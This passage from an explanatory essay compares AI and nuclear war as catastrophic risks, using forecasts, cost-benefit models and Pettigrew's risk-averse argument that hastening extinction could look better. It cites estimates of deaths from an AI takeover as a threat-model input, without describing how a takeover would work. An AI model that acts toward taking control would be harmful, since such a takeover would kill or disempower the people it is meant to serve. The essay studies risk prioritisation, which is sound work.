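With $R(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses $R(p) = p^{1.5}$. Suppose a birdwatcher with this attitude to risk can take a trip that is equally likely to show her 100 new species or nothing at all. She would value it about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35.

Pettigrew considers four futures, measured in years of extraordinarily happy life.

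| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | Almost 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Ordinary expected value favors survival because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Under those weights, a donation that reduced the risk of extinction and raised the other probabilities in proportion would make things worse, and one that hastened a painless extinction would make them better.

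Pettigrew adds that anyone making a dangerous choice for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. For example, if three of eight roped climbers want to turn back, the leader should turn back. Most people are averse to risk, so even someone who isn't might have to choose for others as if they were. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion and says he doesn't know what to make of the argument.

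The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the miserable future had a chance of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same risk aversion would favour survival. It could also favour survival if art, science and other achievements added value to the happy future without making the miserable one any worse, but Pettigrew finds that the happy future would have to become more than 2.5 times as valuable. With the slightly more cautious $R(p) = p^{1.6}$, even making it eight times as valuable isn't enough.

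Another way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to reject Buchak's theory. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier version of the argument, Pettigrew considers a birdwatcher offered two risky trips. Whichever way the migration goes, one trip will show her 100 new species and the other none, so taking both guarantees 100. If she judges each trip separately, she chooses a safe option with 49 species both times and sees only 98. Pettigrew replies that if she knew about both choices in advance, she would plan them together and take the 100. This answers the objection in this case, but people dividing money between causes often make their choices one at a time.

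Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that anyone has to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. The climbers may have a claim against the leader because they never agreed to the danger. The non-identity problem also arises again, because today's choices affect both who future people will be and how cautious they are. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen similarly finds no known way to combine people's risk attitudes that respects those attitudes and still works when the population depends on the choice.

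These replies don't solve the problem for people who are themselves risk-averse, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also have a practical answer. Anyone afraid of a long, miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or mediocre future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Trying to hasten extinction would probably also make misery more likely. Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, so a painless, voluntary end is unrealistic, and the available means, such as war and dangerous AI, could leave people alive and miserable.

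## Does AI risk come first under every way of counting?

If only extinction matters, AI is a much larger risk than nuclear war in the available forecasts. If every death counts equally, the gap is much smaller, and nuclear war can rank first if its assumed death toll is high enough. Neither ranking is enough to decide where to spend more money, because the smaller risk may be cheaper to reduce.

### Multiplying the forecasts by deaths

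In the 2022 tournament's forecasts to 2100, every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so we have to subtract its probability from the catastrophe figure. Let $c$ be the chance of a catastrophe, $e$ the chance of extinction, and $d$ the share of people who die in a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The expected share of humanity killed is

$$(c - e)\,d + e$$

The table sets $d$ at 10%, the lowest toll the tournament's definition allows, and uses today's population of 8.3 billion.

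| Forecasters and threat | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 3.93% | 0.074% | 39 million |
| Superforecasters, AI | 1.75% | 0.38% | 46 million |
| Experts, nuclear war | 7.45% | 0.55% | 107 million |
| Experts, AI | 9% | 3% | 324 million |

AI causes 1.2 times as many expected deaths as nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures and three times as many on the experts'. (The Lancet Commission's count of healthy years gave AI a similarly thin lead of 11%.)

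In superforecasters' forecasts, extinction accounts for 68% of the expected deaths from AI and 16% of those from nuclear war. The nuclear total therefore depends mainly on the share of people who die in wars that leave survivors, and 10% is probably too low an estimate of that share. In Xia's study, the wars that could pass the threshold leave between 14% and 80% of people without food. The 10% figure is probably too low for AI as well, since Greenblatt expects a takeover with survivors to kill about 35% of people on average.

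The next table divides AI's expected harm by nuclear war's. AI comes first wherever the figure is above 1.

| What counts | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Deaths, if catastrophes with survivors kill 10% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Deaths, if they kill 35% | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| Deaths, if they kill 80% in a nuclear war and 35% with AI | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Years of severe suffering (a year for each survivor, a month for each person in an extinction) | 0.45 | 1.2 |
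| Extinction only | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Extinction only, with a far lower nuclear risk | 900 | 7,000 |

If catastrophes that leave survivors kill the same share of people whatever their cause, nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters' figures once that share passes 14%. It never ranks first on the experts' figures, because the experts rate AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause both a catastrophe and extinction. If the shares can differ, nuclear war matches AI on the experts' figures only when the average nuclear catastrophe kills about three-quarters of humanity, which would take a war close to Xia's largest.

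The tournament's threshold also leaves out some nuclear deaths, including those in Outcome A, the war that kills 400 million people. A 10% chance of such a war by 2100 would add 40 million expected deaths. That is enough to double the superforecasters' nuclear total and put nuclear war ahead of AI, but it would not change the experts' ranking.

The last row of the table uses Luke Oman's upper guess of a 0.01% chance that the worst nuclear winter would kill everyone. Combined with the earlier estimates for the chance of a nuclear attack and of a worldwide food shortage, this puts the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at about 0.0004%, which raises the ratio for extinction to the hundreds or thousands. But if catastrophes that leave survivors kill 10% of people, the ratio for deaths rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 for superforecasters and from 3 to 4.9 for experts. Someone who cares about every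 death can therefore accept that nuclear war will almost certainly not cause human extinction and still rank it close to AI.

For people who care mainly about the long-term future, the comparison also depends on whether the survivors of a nuclear war would recover. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war would threaten the future as much as AI extinction does if 8% of nuclear catastrophes with survivors ended in permanent collapse. On the experts' figures, the share would have to be 33%. The real thresholds are higher, because an AI catastrophe could also leave survivors with no control over their future.

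More recent forecasts give mixed support for putting AI first. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but less than a third if it is slow. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade implies 830 million expected deaths from AI, while the experts' nuclear forecasts imply 540 million even if each nuclear catastrophe kills 80% of people. AI therefore comes first on every count of deaths in the table if Hubinger's estimate is right.

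### What is it worth to protect people now alive?

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they regulate cars and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They find that the United States should spend far more on reducing all three, even if future generations don't matter.

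They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the tournament's. Using Ord's estimates, with 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

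They then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and suppose that these would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. They value each American life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. They also assume that all the costs come now and all the benefits in ten years, and discount the benefits by 7% a year:

$$\frac{0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330\text{ million} \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$650\text{ billion}$$

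About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even if only their benefits are counted. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That judgement is plausible, but it covers the whole package, and they admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

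The package also doesn't rank AI against nuclear war. About $300 billion of the itemized costs are for pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. On the cautious assumptions in the formula, a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000. That is about 0.3% of the nuclear risk or 0.15% of the AI risk. Both programmes look worth the money, and AI's advantage is only a factor of two.

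Two assumptions in the calculation could shift this balance. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% for AI as mass death, although it includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control. This may matter little, because Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill 51% of people on average, which is close to the five-ninths in their formula. They also assume that Americans face the same risk as everyone else. That assumption matters more for nuclear war, because American cities are likely targets and the country loses about 99% of its food calories in Xia's largest scenario. A US government that counts only American lives should therefore give nuclear war more weight than the formula gives it, and an Australian government that counts only Australian lives should give it less.

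The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to protect its living members from AI. If $s$ is the share of income it spends, the best level satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, $\delta$ is the chance of extinction, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If an American life is worth $10 million, $V$ is about 180. Even if $\eta$ is only 0.01 and $\delta$ is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

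Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. It assumes a single 1% risk at the end of a decade. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum for the United States at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

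Jones says the same framework could apply to other existential risks, and here we apply it to nuclear war. With the baseline assumptions about money, spending is worthwhile only if the risk of death over the decade exceeds roughly 0.24%. If we spread the expected deaths in the first table evenly to 2100, the experts' AI forecast comes to 0.5% of humanity per decade, which would justify spending about 8% of GDP. Their nuclear forecast is about a third as high, at 0.17%, yet it would justify spending nothing. The superforecasters' figures would justify spending nothing on either threat.

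These zeros are a reason to distrust the assumptions about how much risk money can remove, because it is hard to believe that no cheap measure against either threat is worthwhile. In Jones's baseline, even the first $3.1 trillion, or 1% of American GDP a year for ten years, removes only about 3% of the AI risk. If a few million dollars could fix a dangerous weakness in a nuclear warning system, the best amount to spend on nuclear risk would be more than zero.

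In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask a different question: how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the wealth that advanced AI could bring? They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one that grows by 30% a year after a takeover, unless the AI systems kill everyone immediately. The benefit of consuming an amount $C$ is

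$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\theta$ is above 1, this benefit has an upper limit, so no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of death. With $\theta$ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. With $\theta$ at 2 it should accept about 0.001%, and with $\theta$ at 1 it should accept 45%.

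The results vary so widely that governments can't use the model to set a safe level of risk. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic because most studies of individual behavior find them, but they concede that nobody knows whether the same values describe humanity's attitude to extinction. Jones reached a similar result in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, and also found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. Another writer extended that paper's model to let society pause AI to work on safety and to allow for growth without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

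Growiec and Prettner also estimate that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even with $\theta$ at 1. The figure is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows so fast that people would be back at their starting level in about seven years. It is also for removing the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but that follows only if more research would reduce the risk, which they don't model.

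### What would the next dollar achieve?

The benefit of further work depends on the size of the risk and the share of it that the work would remove. If AI causes three times as many expected deaths as nuclear war, nuclear work still comes first when a dollar would remove a share of nuclear risk more than three times as large as the share of AI risk it would remove. On the superforecasters' figures, a share 1.2 times as large is enough.

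*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison of this kind. It compares spending about $100 million on planning and research for resilient foods, which need little sunlight, with spending more on AI safety, and measures both by how much of humanity's long-term potential they would protect.

To estimate the value of food research, the model multiplied the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war by the share of humanity's potential it would destroy and by the share of that loss the research would prevent. It also included smaller disasters that cut harvests by 10%. One version of the model used a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk and David Denkenberger's inputs, and the other used Anders Sandberg's inputs. In the survey-based version, a nuclear war could destroy between 1% and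 90% of humanity's potential, compared with 5% to 10% in Sandberg's. On average, the research would prevent 30% of the loss from a nuclear war in the survey-based version and 20% in Sandberg's.

The analysis of AI risk used two methods, which put the existential risk at about 4% and 8% on average. It assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. A researcher would cost about $6 million over a career.

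| Spending on resilient foods, compared with AI safety | Survey-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| First dollar | 400 times as effective (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| 100-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The percentages show the confidence, within each model, that food research does more good per dollar. They don't include the chance that the model is wrong, which Denkenberger and colleagues say greatly reduces their overall confidence.

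Much of the advantage of resilient foods comes from how little has been spent on them. The researchers assumed that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, which makes the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to past spending. They put past spending on resilient foods below $1 million and compared it with AI safety at a point where spending had reached $3 billion. The first dollars spent on a neglected problem can therefore do more good even if the problem is much smaller. The advantage shrinks as spending grows, which is why the 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does so much less good than the first.

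Shorter AI timelines would also shrink it. Advanced AI would make food plans obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. In the survey-based version, the plans stay useful for 5 to 50 years, with a midpoint of about 16. If they had only three years, their value would fall to about a fifth, and the 100-millionth dollar spent on them would be worth about the same as a dollar spent on AI safety. Doubling the AI risk as well would put AI safety ahead. But with only three years left, a new safety researcher would also have little time to achieve anything.

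Another reason for caution is that all four researchers are associated with research on resilient foods, though two have also published on AI safety. They did consider that their proposal could backfire, because countries that knew they could survive a nuclear winter might keep larger arsenals. Mikhail Gorbachev said that nuclear winter studies had influenced Soviet cuts. The researchers estimate that larger arsenals would cancel about 4% of the benefit in one version and 0.4% in the other. Those figures seem low but reasonable, since food for survivors would not protect the cities that the bombs hit.

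The comparison also concerns the long-term future, and food research and AI safety come out closer when lives are counted. Denkenberger's earlier work on disasters that cut harvests by 10% estimated that food research would cost between $0.20 and $400 per life saved in expectation. Under the comparison's assumptions about AI, $3 billion would pay for 500 more careers and reduce a risk of about 5.5% by a relative 3%. If every AI catastrophe killed everyone, this would save about 14 million lives in expectation, at roughly $220 each. Both estimates are far below the limit of $7 million per life in the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's test.

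Nobody knows whether doubling the work on AI safety would prevent 3% of bad outcomes. Removing about that share of the risk costs $3.1 trillion in Jones's baseline, a thousand times as much as in Denkenberger's model. AI safety looks like a bargain at Denkenberger's cost but barely worthwhile at Jones's. Estimates of how much risk a given sum would remove therefore differ far more than the two threats differ in expected deaths.

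Spending gives some guidance on which risks are neglected. The US nuclear security agency received about $2 billion for nonproliferation in 2021, and worldwide efforts to prevent nuclear war cost billions of dollars a year. According to figures that Growiec and Prettner cite, people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Spending on AI safety research grew to roughly $110 million by 2023. If each doubling of spending removed the same share of the risk in both fields, an extra dollar for AI safety in 2020 would have removed about 40 times as large a share of AI risk as an extra dollar for nonproliferation would have removed of nuclear risk. Preparing food for a nuclear winter was more neglected than either field.

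But tractability depends only partly on neglect, and nuclear policy has a better record of success. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than 80% from their peak, and only nine governments have to agree to further cuts. Jones, by contrast, compares the danger of AI to giving eight billion people access to the red button. A government with a large budget doesn't have to choose between the two problems. Denkenberger and colleagues want more money for both, and the cost-benefit case for each holds regardless of which ranks first.

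### Should tiny chances of vast losses decide?

Multiplying probabilities by harms can lead to absurd choices when the harm is enormous. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives in expectation, 25 times the 400 million saved by preventing outcome A for certain. Most people would rather save the 400 million, and many philosophers regard it as a kind of fanaticism to keep accepting smaller chances in exchange for larger rewards.

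Shulman and Thornley make a political version of this objection. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in extinction risk, and voters would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley would rather have governments fund every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much as those sacrifices would. Voters who care about the distant future could pay for a few extras, such as refuges from which people could rebuild civilization. Refuges would help much more after a nuclear winter than against a hostile superintelligence that could search for them, so even this extra spending on the distant future doesn't clearly favour putting AI risk first.

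A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. What this rule ignores depends on the period chosen. If the risk is spread evenly across years, the tournament superforecasters' extinction forecasts work out to about 1 in 105,000 a year for nuclear war and 1 in 21,000 for AI. The experts' forecasts work out to about 1 in 14,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 2,600 for AI. Only the experts' AI figure is large enough to count. Over the whole period to 2100, all four count easily. It can't be right to ignore, year after year, a danger that everyone agrees is serious over a lifetime.

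Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas identified a deeper problem with any such limit. Suppose someone can save a large number of people for certain, then gets a series of offers. Each lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value but makes the number saved vastly larger. Accepting every offer leads to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. Refusing means that at some point the person won't accept a slightly lower chance of success for any gain, however large. Both are hard to accept, so the objection shows that we shouldn't trust expected value equally at every scale, but not that it is wrong.

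The objection affects the argument from nuclear extinction more than anything else in this comparison. If the probability of nuclear extinction by 2100 is about 0.0004%, as Oman's upper guess implies, that argument for nuclear work relies on multiplying a very small chance by a very large future. Forecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% to 8%, so the argument based on hundreds of millions of deaths doesn't rely on such a small chance.

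Concern about AI extinction is harder to dismiss as fanatical. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, around half an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. The objection is stronger against someone who starts from a much lower estimate, such as 0.01%, and then reaches a huge priority by counting 10⁵² computer minds. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can justify the priority by counting only the people alive now.

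A single person's contribution is very unlikely to prevent a disaster, and this is equally true of disarmament campaigners and AI researchers. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, but few people conclude that elections don't matter.

### When AI makes nuclear war more likely

All these comparisons treat the two threats as separate, yet AI could help cause a nuclear war. Nuclear peace depends partly on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Shulman and Thornley note that much of the nuclear risk may come from future technology that puts this ability in doubt. If better sensors and software let one country find its rival's missiles and submarines, that country might be tempted to strike first, and the rival might fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

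AI could also become part of the systems that detect attacks and pass on launch orders. Officials might then have less time or less reason to question a false alarm. Shulman and Thornley want the US government to promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and to press other countries to do the same. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar recommendation in 2021. This work reduces both a nuclear risk and an AI risk, so it has no obvious place in a budget that separates the two.

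How we classify such wars can change the ranking. Suppose AI would be responsible for a quarter of the expected deaths from nuclear war in the first table, and the forecasters hadn't already included these deaths in their AI figures. Moving them from the nuclear column to the AI column raises the ratio of AI deaths to nuclear deaths from 1.2 to 1.9 on the superforecasters' forecasts, and from 3 to 4.3 on the experts'. This doesn't change anyone's risk, and an arms control treaty might still be the best way to prevent those wars.

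McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that war could in turn increase the risk from AI. Countries that are in a conflict or fear one have more reason to rush dangerous systems into use, so easing tension between nuclear powers could make AI safer. Growiec and Prettner point out that a powerful AI system could either enforce nuclear disarmament or make escalation easier.

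The timing of AI therefore matters for nuclear policy. McAleese distinguishes a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a *step risk*, which comes with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, while the arrival of superintelligence is mostly a step risk. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war for longer without any protection a safe system could provide.

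McAleese guesses that each extra year of research would lower the AI risk by about one percentage point. If a takeover kills half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, a year's delay would save about 42 million lives in expectation. The experts' nuclear forecasts imply about 1.4 million expected deaths a year. Delay would therefore be worth it even if research lowered the risk only a thirtieth as fast as McAleese guesses, provided that nuclear war is the only other danger and the delay doesn't make war more likely. An agreed pause might well meet the second condition, but it might not be met if one nuclear power tried to force a pause on another.
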